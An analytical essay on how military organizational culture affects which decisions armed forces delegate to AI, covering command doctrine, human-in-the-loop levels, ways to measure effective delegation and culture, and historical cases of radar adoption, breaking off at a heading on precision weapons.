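# How military organizational culture affects the delegation of decisions to AI

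## Military culture, command and delegation to machines

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, suggest targets, plan supplies and steer weapons, and some already do so in combat. A person still makes the decision in some cases, while the software makes it in others. Delegation means giving a person or a machine the authority to make a decision within limits that someone else has set.

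Two armies with similar software could delegate very different decisions to it. One might let it pick targets for the artillery but have an officer approve every shot, while the other lets it fire at any vehicle that matches a list. The forecasting question is which decisions each military will delegate to AI, and why militaries with similar technology would differ.

Military culture is one proposed explanation for how much militaries delegate to machines, but there are others. A country that is losing a war and running out of soldiers may delegate decisions to machines regardless of its military culture. A force without money or engineers may lack machines that can make those decisions. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors to interact in determining how far AI upsets the military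 balance of power. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much culture matters. Culture is useful for forecasting only if it explains something that need, money and skill do not.

### Organizational, strategic and national culture

The organizational culture of an armed force, or of one service within it, is its members' shared assumptions and habits about how to fight, command, and handle error and responsibility. The historians Mansoor and Murray write in *The Culture of Military Organizations* that members often follow these habits without noticing. *Culture and Military Organizations* (2019) explains that the habits form when people solve a problem, find that the solution works well enough to treat as valid, and teach it to newcomers as the correct way. Few organizations devote as many resources to assimilating their members as militaries do, according to the political scientist Elizabeth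 Kier, whom Monahan quotes in *Military Culture and Fighting Power*.

Habits learned this way are lasting but not permanent. Before Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Horatio Nelson told his captains that none of them could go far wrong by laying his ship next to an enemy's, which left much to their own judgment. By Mansoor and Murray's account, the captains of the British battle fleet showed none of that independence at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The navy's humiliated leaders then changed the culture again, in time for the Second World War. Mansoor and Murray regard this as unusual, since even a catastrophic defeat often leaves a military's culture much as it was. A forecaster can therefore usually assume that a culture will hold for a few years, but that assumption is much weaker over a few decades.

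Strategic culture is a state's wider inherited beliefs about war, threats and the use of force. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, an early study of the idea, Snyder (1977) argued that American plans for limited nuclear war clashed with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not show the restraint the Americans expected. Forecasts about AI need the same caution that Snyder applied to this argument, noting that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that old beliefs could change, and that the pressures of an actual crisis might matter as much as doctrine.

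Mansoor and Murray hold that strategic culture influences organizational culture considerably but is distinct from it. They argue, for example, that centuries of invasion left Russia deeply suspicious of its neighbours, which is a matter of strategic culture. Whether a Russian captain may change a route of march without asking is a matter of organizational culture, and the history of invasion does not determine the answer.

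National culture is broader than either, covering the manners and values that people in a country share at school and at work as well as in uniform. Farrell and Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, expect culture to shape military AI at the organizational, national and international levels, and they think that groups of states and scientific communities may come to share ideas about how it should be used. But national culture cannot explain why two services of the same country behave differently, as they often do.

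The US Air Force and the US Navy differ in how they delegate decisions. *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024) traces the Air Force's habit of central control partly to the American defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943. Each air unit there answered to the ground commander it supported, and critics at the time said this wasted aircraft. Airmen came to insist that one officer control all aircraft in a theater of war. That officer's operations center now issues a detailed order matching aircraft to targets and missions. Under the Navy's tradition of "command by negation", a captain acts on his own judgment and a superior steps in only to stop him.

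The two services share a president, a legal system and a national culture, so none of these explains the difference between them. Organizational culture might explain it, but so might the work itself. Aircraft are scarce, and a bomber may depend on a tanker and a radar plane from other commands, so somebody has to coordinate them. For most of naval history, admirals ashore could not reach ships at sea. Each service's habits probably began as sensible responses to these conditions, which makes it hard to say how much influence the habits have apart from the conditions.

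### Command, and what a commander keeps

Command is the authority a designated officer has over assigned forces. The US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a manual since replaced, distinguished two basic concepts of command. In mission command, a superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. In detailed command, a superior prescribes the method and subordinates need approval to depart from it.

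The replacement manual, the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), reproduces a Civil War letter as a model of the first approach. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and push as far as he could into enemy country. Grant did not set a plan of campaign, but he asked to see Sherman's. A detailed order would have specified the roads, dates and units.

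The doctrine of mission command comes from the Prussian army. After Napoleon routed it at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers spent decades working out how to direct large armies over wide battlefields. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, held that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so officers on the spot had to decide for themselves. The army wrote this approach, known as *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888. The Australian Army Research Centre discusses the problem that later writers have broadened the term in several ways.

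*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes the origin of mission command largely to technology: nineteenth-century armies moved too fast, and over too great a distance, for one person to run the battle. If so, sensors and networks that let headquarters see the battlefield again remove part of the original case for mission command. The remaining reason for it is the risk that the enemy will cut the network. Kikuchi recounts that US Air Force officers had come to fear that China or Russia would disrupt the links to the operations center or destroy the center itself. This fear led the Air Force to formally adopt mission command in 2021, though a new doctrine does not immediately change officers' habits.

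Armies vary their style of command with the task. The US Army's manual recommends tight control for the landing phase of a helicopter assault, where many units must arrive in sequence, and loose control for a pursuit. Trust, training and the level of risk also affect the choice.

Under US Army doctrine, commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for everything their subordinates do, and subordinates answer to the commander for how they use that authority. The commander also sets the limits, supplies the means and reserves some decisions entirely.

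*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a robot, unlike a lieutenant, cannot face a court martial for misusing authority. Delegating to a machine therefore leaves one fewer person to hold to account. Some enthusiasts find this manageable. A contributor to War on the Rocks, who runs AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at home to buy underpriced computer hardware, wants the US Department of Defense to treat such agents as subordinates by putting them under commanders, qualifying them on real missions and making humans responsible for the risk. Officers who readily trust lieutenants may not extend the same trust to software, since trust between soldiers grows out of shared training and experience.

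### One strike, from detection to attack

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) opens with an illustrative scene east of Bakhmut in Ukraine. A decision-support system alerts a captain at a forward position that a suspected armored column has halted three kilometers to the north. The captain requests a strike, and it lands moments later. This kind of software sorts information, proposes options or nominates targets for a human to accept or reject, and it could take part in each step of the strike.

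The first step is detection. Drones and satellites send back more footage than analysts can watch, but software can search it for shapes and heat. Matei and Reed cite public reports that the American Maven Smart System cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute.

Next, the warm shape in the ravine must be identified before it can be treated as a target. In the scene, the software infers from supply patterns that the enemy may be preparing an artillery position there. Models trained on past data can also narrow the range of explanations a commander considers, even though a column that behaves like earlier artillery units may be something else.

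A person or a machine then has to decide whether to strike. Software can rank the column against other targets, propose a weapon and estimate the danger to people nearby. The captain in the scene makes the request without looking at the full video feeds.

In the attack itself, software can guide the munition and find the target again if it moves or if jamming cuts the radio link.

Three phrases describe the human's place in all this. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part once the system is running. Applied to the strike, they come to this:

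| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An analyst confirms each sighting before it goes on the map | Sightings appear automatically and an analyst can delete them | Sightings appear and nobody reviews them |
| Identification | An officer classifies the column as enemy | The software's label stands unless an officer changes it | The software's label stands |
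| Decision to strike | A commander approves this strike | The order goes out after a short delay unless a commander vetoes it | The software orders a strike on anything that meets preset criteria |
| Attack | An operator confirms the target just before impact | An operator watches and can abort | The weapon completes the attack alone |

Under the Navy's command by negation, a captain acts without waiting for approval unless an admiral objects. Human "on the loop" control is the same arrangement with a machine in the captain's place. Command by negation works at sea because the admiral usually has time to object, so a veto is much less useful over a system that reacts in milliseconds.

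One military can sit in different columns of the table at different steps, which official descriptions tend to obscure. For example, an officer may approve every strike while nobody reviews the detections. If the software misses a convoy, the officer never learns of it, and if it labels a bus as a troop carrier, the officer sees a troop carrier. The officer is in the loop for the strike decision, but no human has reviewed most of the information behind it. Even when humans are out of the loop at every step, people have still set limits on what they delegate by choosing the target types, the area and the hours of operation.

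### Buying, using and delegating

Spending on AI is a poor guide to how many decisions a military has delegated, because a military can buy AI and seldom use it, or use it every day without delegating anything of consequence. In a report covered by The Washington Times (2026), two executives of the AI company Scale AI complained that large language models in national security mostly serve "clever junior staffers" who summarize emails and draft memos. The executives sell more ambitious systems, so they have a reason to belittle this use, but an officer who reads a machine's summary and then decides has delegated little beyond the choice of what to leave out. A military can also delegate a major decision with hardly any computing, as when a sea mine's simple sensor determines which ship it blows up.

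The rules are also an imperfect guide to how much people delegate in practice, because people trust machines too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice when the user could have checked it, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice. Captain Nathanial Catt, in a 2021 paper on the US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command* reading list, describes a similar pair of errors as the "misuse" of unreliable systems and the "disuse" of reliable ones. If an officer with a strong automation bias approves every strike, the human decision is only a formality. An officer with a strong aversion may switch off a system that has full authority to act.

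### Who gains the decision

When a machine takes over a decision, some person usually loses it, and that may not be the person who delegated it. The same software can centralize power or disperse it, as two versions of the earlier example of the column in the ravine show. In the first, headquarters sets the rules for which vehicles count, how confident the software must be and which areas are off limits. Every drone along the front reports to the headquarters' system, which assigns the guns directly, and the captain learns of the strike only when it lands. In the second, the captain's unit carries the software on its own drones. Jamming has cut the link to headquarters, so the captain, knowing what the brigade commander wants, finds the column and decides alone to strike it.

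Kikuchi cites a 2009 study by Clint Hinote, which found that the networks of the 1990s let a theatre-level air commander direct individual aircraft, as happened over Bosnia in 1995. Several officers whose papers are in the US Army Transformation and Training Command's list warn that AI will extend this centralization. Captain Stephanie Albanese argued in 2025 that senior commanders who see everything their forward units see will feel less need to leave decisions to those units. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele suggested in 2020 that commanders could issue orders to drone swarms as pre-programmed mission profiles or algorithms. Steele meant this as a form of mission command, and it may be one for the officer who launches the swarm. But if headquarters writes the profile, it is closer to detailed command than almost any order a human subordinate has had to follow.

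Others expect the opposite, at least in the West. Experts in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* argue that the chaos of war favours using AI to support junior units, and the article suggests that democracies may have an advantage in doing so. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* takes a similar view of Western forces because they have a long tradition of decentralised command. This expectation is based on their culture, not on evidence of what they have done with AI. The same article also gives a reason to doubt it, since the French Army, which belongs to that tradition, has found that some of its own centralising digital tools slow down or discourage initiative among subordinates.

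## Measuring delegation and culture separately

To test whether Western armies' traditions will lead them to use AI to support junior officers, a forecaster needs one record of which decisions a military leaves to machines and another of its culture. The forecaster must compile each record without relying on the other. If the forecaster counts a tradition of trusting lieutenants as evidence of how an army uses software, they will find that culture and delegation match, whatever the army actually does.

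### A grid for delegation

Researchers can record delegation in a grid, with a row for each type of decision and a column for each level of authority. The columns correspond to having a human in, on or out of the loop, except that in the last column the machine also reports afterwards what it did.

| Decision | Advise | Act unless stopped | Act and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting data | Software suggests which footage an analyst should watch first | Software deletes footage after an hour unless an analyst saves it | Software deletes footage and keeps a list of what it deleted |
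| Proposing options | Staff officers consider the software's plans alongside their own | The software's shortlist goes to the commander unless the staff change it | The shortlist goes straight to the commander and the staff get a copy |
| Nominating targets | An analyst decides whether a flagged building joins the target list | The building joins the list unless an analyst removes it | The building joins the list and analysts get a daily summary |
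| Attacking | An operator approves each strike | The strike follows a countdown unless an operator aborts it | The weapon strikes, then transmits what it hit |
| Planning a campaign | A general adopts or rejects a draft plan | Changes to the plan take effect each morning unless the general objects | Software reassigns units and notifies the general |
| Nuclear use | Software assesses a warning and a national leader decides | A launch order goes out unless the leader cancels it | Software launches when preset conditions hold |

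Each row should specify the service, system, date and conditions, since a warship's crew may let its defenses fire automatically only when under missile attack. The forecaster then rates each row twice, once for the authority the machine has under the rules and once for the authority it has in practice. The forecaster should not add the rows into a single score, because a military that automates its filing but not its attacks could get the same score as one that does the reverse.

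Published comparisons of military AI often measure adoption instead of delegation. *The Very Long Game*, a study of 25 countries, compares how each one thinks about, develops, organizes, funds, fields and trains for military AI. Its overview covers late 2023 and early 2024, and cautions that it sometimes treats a single project as a national focus. Adoption, like spending, is a poor guide to delegation, but these comparisons help rule out some kinds of delegation, since a military cannot delegate target selection to software it does not have.

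### Signs of effective delegation

The second mark in each row records effective delegation, which is how far people act on machine outputs without an independent human check, regardless of the rules. One sign of it is how much time reviewers have for each recommendation.

Suppose a targeting cell receives 60 recommendations an hour and its rules require a person to approve every one. If two reviewers split the work, they have two minutes per recommendation. If 30 of the recommendations arrive within ten minutes, the reviewers have only 40 seconds for each.

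Two minutes may be enough to check a radar track over empty sea. For a building in a city, an independent check might mean reviewing the original footage, looking for civilians and consulting the list of protected sites. If that takes ten minutes, two reviewers can properly check 12 of the 60 recommendations, and the cell would need ten reviewers to check them all. The other 48 must either wait or be approved after only a glance, in which case the log will still contain 60 human approvals.

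The formal mark for this cell belongs under "advise". Its effective mark belongs further right, because for most recommendations a reviewer has time, at best, to stop an obvious mistake. The forecaster should choose the threshold for moving the mark before seeing the data, to avoid adjusting it to suit a favored conclusion. One possible rule is to move the mark when reviewers have time to check fewer than half of the recommendations independently, though any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

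The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, means little without the software's error rate. If reviewers override 1 percent of recommendations, the software may be right 99 percent of the time, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything they see. Suppose 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who override 1 percent miss at least nine in ten errors, which suggests automation bias. Reviewers who override 30 percent override at least 20 correct recommendations for every 100 they review, which suggests algorithm aversion. A military can test its reviewers directly by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

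Staffing is easier to see from outside because budgets, organization charts and job advertisements sometimes show it. If a unit doubles the number of targets it handles and halves its analysts, each target gets a quarter of the human attention it got before. Analysts who no longer look for targets themselves may also lose the ability to notice when the software is wrong.

Punishment affects what reviewers do when they are unsure. If a commander reprimands officers for missed targets but never for mistaken strikes, an unsure reviewer has good reason to approve the recommendation. If only mistaken strikes end careers, the same reviewer will probably reject it or pass it to someone more senior. Inquiries and courts martial provide some evidence of which errors a military punishes, but they mostly cover errors that became public.

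Militaries seldom release logs of review times or overrides, so outsiders often have to rely on testimony and leaks. Where the evidence is thin, the forecaster should mark a range of columns instead of one.

### Evidence about culture

Elizabeth Kier, who studied French military doctrine between the world wars, recommends identifying a military's culture through its academy curricula, training manuals, officers' personal histories, internal communications and leading journals (Kier 1996, in *The Culture of National Security*). Kier also advises looking for people and ideas that members treat as deviant. In 1936 Charles de Gaulle, then an army officer, asked a member of parliament to support his plan for an armored force. Fellow officers were scandalized that he had gone to a politician, and the high command dropped him from the promotion list the next year. Their reaction showed a rule against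 officers seeking politicians' support, which a training manual would be unlikely to mention.

Each kind of evidence has characteristic gaps:

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | How leaders want officers to fight and command | Whether officers comply |
| Officer education | The assumptions that instructors pass to newcomers | What newcomers unlearn in their first unit |
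| Promotion | Which careers the service rewards | Why it rewards them, since selection boards rarely explain themselves |
| Treatment of mistakes | How much risk a subordinate can safely take | Mistakes that subordinates conceal, perhaps most often where punishment is harshest |
| Exercises | Who makes decisions when a plan fails | Conduct in real danger, or in any situation the organizers did not script |
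| Surveys | What members say they believe, in a form that allows comparison | What they do |
| Text analysis | Changes in official language over many years, as in studies of China's military newspaper | Private beliefs and anything censors remove |

In measuring culture, exercises and how mistakes are treated probably deserve the most weight, because they show people making decisions that have consequences for them. Doctrine deserves less weight. Mansoor and Murray quote the view that organizational culture is more likely than explicit policy to determine what an organization does.

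How mistakes are treated is also one sign of effective delegation, so the same evidence could end up in both records. The forecaster can prevent this by using only the treatment of errors involving AI for the delegation record, and only the treatment of other errors, such as a training accident or a lost convoy, for the culture record.

### Surveys of cadets and pilots

Surveys are the easiest source to compare across countries. The sociologist Joseph Soeters published one in 1997 that covered military academies in 13 countries, among them West Point, Sandhurst and Saint-Cyr. At least 40 people answered at each academy, and 93 percent of respondents were under 30. Soeters used a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which includes a measure of "power distance", or how far people accept that power is unequal. Yu (2013), in *Are Soldiers as a Special Community?*, compared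 the scores for 12 of the countries with Hofstede's civilian scores, which came mainly from employees of the computer company IBM:

| Country | Civilian power distance | Cadet power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18 | 92 |
| Norway | 31 | 26 |
| Germany | 35 | 63 |
| Britain | 35 | 131 |
| Netherlands | 38 | 96 |
| Canada | 39 | 75 |
| United States | 40 | 84 |
| Hungary | 46 | 58 |
| Italy | 50 | 114 |
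| Spain | 57 | 92 |
| Belgium | 65 | 95 |
| France | 68 | 116 |
| Average | 43.5 | 86.8 |

Cadets scored higher than civilians everywhere except Norway. They were also less individualistic, averaging 51 against 75 for civilians. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much uncertainty bothered them. Yu concluded that the military profession influences soldiers' values more than national culture does.

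In these figures, a country's civilian culture is a poor guide to its military culture. Across the 12 countries, the correlation between civilian and cadet power distance scores is only about 0.34, so civilian scores account for roughly a ninth of the variation among cadets. Denmark's civilians had the lowest power distance of the 12, yet its cadets scored higher than American ones. Military culture also varied widely between countries, with cadets' scores ranging from 26 in Norway to 131 in Britain.

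Yu added a sample of 359 Taiwanese officers, who scored 36 on power distance against 58 for Taiwanese civilians, and 76 on individualism against 17. Taiwan's Confucian culture would have been a poor guide to how deferential these officers were. But they ranked from major to colonel, while Soeters mostly surveyed people at the start of their careers, so rank might explain the result as well as nationality does.

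There are other reasons for caution about these numbers. Samples of 40 are small, and IBM employees are an odd comparison group for cadets. On Hofstede's scale of "masculinity", roughly a preference for achievement over caring, the cadets averaged minus 5, although the index should run from 0 to 100. Yu wrote to Soeters to ask why but received no answer.

A later study used a better comparison group. *The Methodological Approach of the Study on the Differences between Civilian Students* (2007) describes interviews with 3,015 cadets and civilian students in 13 countries. On values such as tradition, religion and left-right politics, *Value Orientations and Political Attitudes among Future Military and Civilian Elites* (2007) found that the differences between countries were mostly larger than those between cadets and students. This may not contradict Yu, because the two studies measured different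 things, and an army could change how recruits think about obedience without changing their political views.

Surveys also cannot easily separate what a military teaches from whom it attracts. Yu describes research by Robert Priest and Johnst Beach that followed West Point cadets for four years. The cadets held stronger values than other college students when they arrived, and their scores fell during training.

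None of these surveys measured delegation to machines, and a high power distance score is not enough to tell whether commanders would delegate more or less to them. A commander who expects obedience might refuse to let software decide anything, or might welcome software that simply carries out orders. Surveys about a particular service are more useful. Pierce asked 533 US Army officers about their service's culture, and they wanted more flexibility than they saw in it. Their answers are direct evidence of the habits officers think they work under, though they cover only one army.

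Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so their attitudes to it are better documented than soldiers'. *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation* (Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt, 1997) surveyed nearly 6,000 airline pilots in about a dozen countries. Attitudes generally varied more between countries than between airlines in the same country, or between pilots of different aircraft at the same airline. Countries differed most in how much pilots liked automation and preferred to use it. The pilots flew similar aircraft and had broadly similar training, so differences in equipment are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

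Pilots are reasonable stand-ins for soldiers in that both work in hierarchies, follow written procedures and sometimes have to decide quickly whether to believe a machine. But an airline's autopilot has passed years of testing, no enemy is trying to deceive it, and the pilot is on board if it fails. An officer reviewing targets may be far from the people a mistake would kill and may never learn of it. The survey also recorded opinions, which may reflect what pilots commonly say about automation more than what they do with it. The survey is therefore decent evidence that national differences can survive within a technical profession, but weak evidence about which armies will trust AI.

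The differences are also not necessarily permanent. In *Cockpit Culture Clash*, Pierobon (2026) argues that airlines should train multinational crews in a professional culture that overrides national norms. Militaries put effort into assimilating recruits, which is another reason to study the culture of the service before that of the country.

### The circularity objection

Explanations based on culture can easily become circular. An observer sees that an army keeps decisions at headquarters, infers that it has a centralizing culture, and then cites that culture to explain the same behavior. No behavior could count against such an explanation.

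Kuznar, Heath and Popp (2023) encountered this problem in *Strategic Culture* when they reviewed 22 definitions of strategic culture, some of which included behavior. They counted only traditional, repeated behavior as part of the culture and left other actions for the culture to explain. This only partly solves the problem. An army that has centralized decisions for 50 years will probably do so next year, but its record doesn't show that culture is the cause, because the army may also have had the same enemy and the same shortage of trained officers throughout that time.

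Kier offers a better answer. In the 1920s the French army planned to begin any war with Germany by attacking. In 1929 it switched to a defensive doctrine, under which headquarters controlled battles by strict timetable. Hitler was not yet in power and Germany had not begun to rearm, so the German threat does not explain the timing. Memories of the First World War do not explain it well either, since French generals debated offensive plans throughout the following decade and often endorsed them.

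Kier's explanation combines a political decision with a military belief. In 1928 the parties of the left and center cut compulsory service to one year because they feared that a long-serving army might turn on the republic. French officers believed that only long-serving professionals could carry out an attack, so they concluded that the new law left them no choice but defense, although the army had the money and ideas for an offensive doctrine.

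To avoid circularity, Kier looked for evidence of this belief outside the decision it was supposed to explain. Before 1914, French commanders received intelligence that Germany would put short-service troops in its front line. They dismissed it because they did not think such troops could attack, and so underestimated the German offensive by at least 680,000 soldiers. Officers who were only using the belief as an excuse would hardly have relied on it to estimate the size of an invasion.

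Kier also checked whether others in the same position reached the same conclusion. The German army had reservists too, and planned to use them just like its regular troops. At the Versailles peace talks, Britain and France both wanted to limit German military power, but France proposed allowing Germany only conscripts, while Britain insisted on a small professional army. If circumstances alone had determined these views, the two allies should have agreed.

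A forecaster can apply the same method to AI. The evidence about culture should come from before a military acquired the software, or from practices that do not involve it, such as who may change a patrol route. The forecaster should then write down which results would count against the prediction and look for another military with similar technology and threats but different habits. Ideally, one person would fill in the delegation grid and another would assess the culture, with the country's name removed from the documents where possible to make it harder to fall back on stereotypes.

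Kier's method leaves some problems unsolved. Some of the evidence for the French belief, such as General Maxime Weygand's 1932 complaints about conscripts, dates from after the change of doctrine and could be a justification for it. France is also a single case, and Kier knew the outcome when choosing what to look for.

The most serious problem for forecasting is that French officers already held the same belief before 1928, while their war plans were still offensive. Someone who understood their culture perfectly in 1925 would still have needed to foresee the conscription law to predict the change of doctrine. With AI, the equivalent might be a budget cut, a new law or a war.

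Even a correct prediction of doctrine may not reveal how an army will perform. Porch reviews Kier's later book on the subject in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*. He disputes the claim that doctrine led to the French and British defeat, and blames poor execution instead. His criticism leaves Kier's account of where the doctrine came from largely intact.

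## How different militaries absorbed radar and precision weapons

Kier's study covers a single army, and a forecast needs more cases. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases used to estimate a starting probability. Radar and precision weapons are candidates for AI's reference class because several militaries had each technology at about the same time and used it differently. For each case, a forecaster needs to know who had the device, who reorganized command around it, what authority moved, and to whom.

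### From a coastal station to a pilot

*From radio to radar* (Beyerchen, 1996) begins with Christian Hülsmeyer, a young German who by 1904 had patented a device that used reflected radio waves to detect objects about five kilometers away. His demonstrations impressed shipping companies, but none bought the device. Money was short, ships already had wireless telegraphy, and owners were unsure how the patent related to Marconi's wireless monopoly. Beyerchen thinks that tight budgets and adequate substitutes are nearly constant in history, so an invention catches on when laymen can imagine what it might do.

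Fear of bombers seems to have helped Britain adopt radar. In air exercises in 1934, most of the bombers reached London without seeing a fighter, even after the organizers told the fighter controllers where the bombers were. *Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) describes an underfunded and outnumbered Royal Air Force turning to radar because it had no other way to catch up. Scientists demonstrated the principle in February 1935, and by the summer of 1940 a chain of radar stations covered the approaches to Britain.

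Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, described how the system worked in his official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946). A coastal station could usually detect aircraft about 80 miles away, though not if they flew below 1,000 feet. The station telephoned each position to a "filter room" at Command headquarters. Several stations might report the same aircraft in slightly different places, so the staff there merged the reports into one track. They also had to work out whether the aircraft were British, so liaison officers from the RAF's bomber and coastal forces sat in the room because they knew where their own planes were.

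The filter room then sent the track by direct telephone line to headquarters at three levels simultaneously: Command, the regional groups, and the smaller sectors within each group. Once the raid crossed the coast, the radars could no longer follow it and a corps of volunteer observers tracked it by eye and ear. Each level made its own decisions:

| Who | What they decided |
|---|---|
| Filter room | Which reports described the same aircraft, and whether it was hostile |
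| Command headquarters | Which group should take a raid, if there was any doubt |
| Group commander | Which sector should meet the raid, and with how many fighters |
| Sector commander | Which units took off, and the course and height they flew |
| Pilots | How to attack once they saw the enemy |

Pilots lost the most authority. Before radar, they flew standing patrols and searched for bombers themselves. Once radar was in use, a controller on the ground told them when to take off and where to go.

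But Dowding left these decisions to his subordinates. He thought it "quite impossible" to run tactics from Command headquarters, and expected even group commanders to be too busy in heavy fighting to handle the details of an interception. So although all the radar reports went to one room, the officers who acted on them sat one or two levels lower. A forecaster who recorded only that the RAF "centralized" would miss this delegation of tactical decisions.

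The RAF had to fit the system to its pilots' habits. Pilots tended to ignore orders from people behind desks, so the controllers were usually former pilots, and Dowding and his scientific advisers told the pilots in person that they could not hunt for enemy aircraft on their own. The RAF had also rehearsed for years. In trials that began in 1936, the officer directing the fighters gave up on mechanical calculators and judged a perfect interception by eye. The scientist Henry Tizard then worked out a rule simple enough to use quickly, in which the fighters mirrored the bombers' angle of approach so that their paths met. By the end of 1936, more than 90 percent of interceptions succeeded if the bombers kept to a known height.

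Wartime official figures also put the rate above 90 percent by the end of the battle, compared with about 30 percent for fighters in France a few months earlier. Dowding was more modest, writing that controllers made interceptions in "a good percentage of occasions by day" and that the system was not accurate enough at night unless searchlights lit up the raiders.

No one could have predicted exactly where these decisions would end up from the RAF's culture. Many RAF officers wanted to move the filtering down to the groups, because one room could be overloaded or bombed. Dowding refused until the Air Staff overruled him in October 1940. Group commanders also disagreed about how to fight. The group north of London repeatedly failed to protect the airfields of the group to its south, which could request help but not demand it.

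### Other air forces and navies with radar

Other militaries' experience with radar varied widely, and Germany appears twice here because its practice changed so much:

| Case | Radar | Command arrangements | Authority that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940 | National chain | Filter room, groups and sectors | Search, from pilots to sector controllers |
| Germany, December 1939 | Good early-warning sets | No link between air force radars and fighters | Almost none |
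| Germany, night defense from 1941 | Several sets in each zone | One controller per zone | Search, from pilots to zone controllers |
| US Army, Pearl Harbor, 1941 | A few mobile sets | A new, partly staffed information center | Almost none |
| US Navy, 1942–45 | Sets on most major warships | An information center on each ship | Search, from pilots to controllers aboard ship |
| Japan's navy, Midway, 1942 | None on its carriers | Lookouts | None |

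In December 1939 a German radar detected British bombers an hour before they reached the coast, but its operators had no way to speak to the fighters. More than 100 German aircraft took off, and fewer than half found the bombers. The Germans still shot down about half the British force, so the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had little reason to think anything was wrong.

Command culture alone does not explain how the Luftwaffe used radar. Germany was the home of *Auftragstaktik* (mission command), and a Luftwaffe intelligence report of August 1940 treated British ground control as a weakness that would tie fighters to their sectors. But when the RAF bombed Germany by night, the Luftwaffe adopted a stricter version of ground control. It divided the approaches into zones, and in each one a controller used radar to steer a single fighter toward a single bomber. The Luftwaffe made this change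 within two years because its crews could not see the bombers in the dark, not because German command traditions had changed.

British officers reached the same conclusion about night fighting. In a later despatch in The London Gazette, Fighter Command explained that only a controller on the ground could bring a pilot close enough to a bomber in the dark. The coastal radars and observers were too imprecise for this, so the RAF needed special radar stations inland. Two air forces with different traditions had moved the same decision from pilots to ground controllers because pilots could no longer make it. This is the best evidence in the radar cases that practical need can outweigh organizational culture.

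There are other explanations for Germany's slow start. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) blames competing German agencies that did not tell each other what they were doing, whereas a committee under Tizard gave British research money and direction. The United States lagged behind both countries, partly because nobody coordinated its research either. In *Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that Britain had the easier task in 1940, because defending a known area suits a fixed routine, while Germany was trying to bomb Britain into giving in. If Lindsay is right, it is hard to compare how the two air forces handled command that year, because the forces were doing different jobs.

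The radar at Pearl Harbor worked. A US Army station picked up the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they arrived, and its operators telephoned the information center, where most of the staff had gone off duty. The officer who took the call, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, knew that a flight of American bombers was due that morning, assumed the radar had found them, and did not pass on the warning. Dowding said that telling friend from enemy was the filter room's most difficult and most important task. The Army had the equipment and an information center, but nobody there had both the information to identify the aircraft and a clear duty to raise the alarm.

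The US Navy also used radar poorly at first. Its first radar rooms did little more than track planes and ships, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *CIC Yesterday and Today*, and they had no plotting tables or space for any. Controllers used radar to direct fighters at Coral Sea and Midway in 1942, with limited success. The rooms grew into combat information centers, where sailors combined reports from radar, radio and lookouts. In July 1945, the US Navy's *CIC Manual* set out the practice for the whole fleet.

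The textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* gives the center's mission as keeping command informed, so the captain kept his formal authority. In practice, an officer in the center told fighter pilots where to fly, and a captain with minutes to react to a kamikaze had little chance to check the plot against the raw reports. The captain's formal authority and the center's effective authority would therefore get different marks on the grid for measuring delegation.

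In *Information at Sea* (2013), the historian Timothy Wolters traces this development from the Civil War onward and disputes an earlier explanation based on culture. According to Kuehn's review, the historian Susan Douglas had argued that the Navy was not the kind of organization to sponsor radio, because radio threatened its captains' autonomy. That would have been a reasonable forecast for a service that prized independent captains, but it was wrong. Wolters found that naval officers at the time recognized both radio's potential and its limits.

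Wolters and Kuehn instead credit the Navy with an innovative culture. They may be right, but knowing that the Navy won makes it easier to call its culture innovative. Kuehn is also not a neutral judge, because he ran one of these centers on an aircraft carrier and wrote a book on innovation in the same navy. The Navy was both independent and interested in technology, and a forecaster in 1900 could only have guessed which trait would matter more.

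Japan's navy provides little evidence about how culture affects delegation. Its four carriers at Midway had no radar, so their officers had no radar picture to give a controller. A forecaster should treat this as a lack of equipment rather than a refusal to delegate. Culture might have influenced the research and priorities that left the navy behind, but that would not show how Japanese commanders would have used radar.

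### The Soviet, American and Israeli paths to precision weapons

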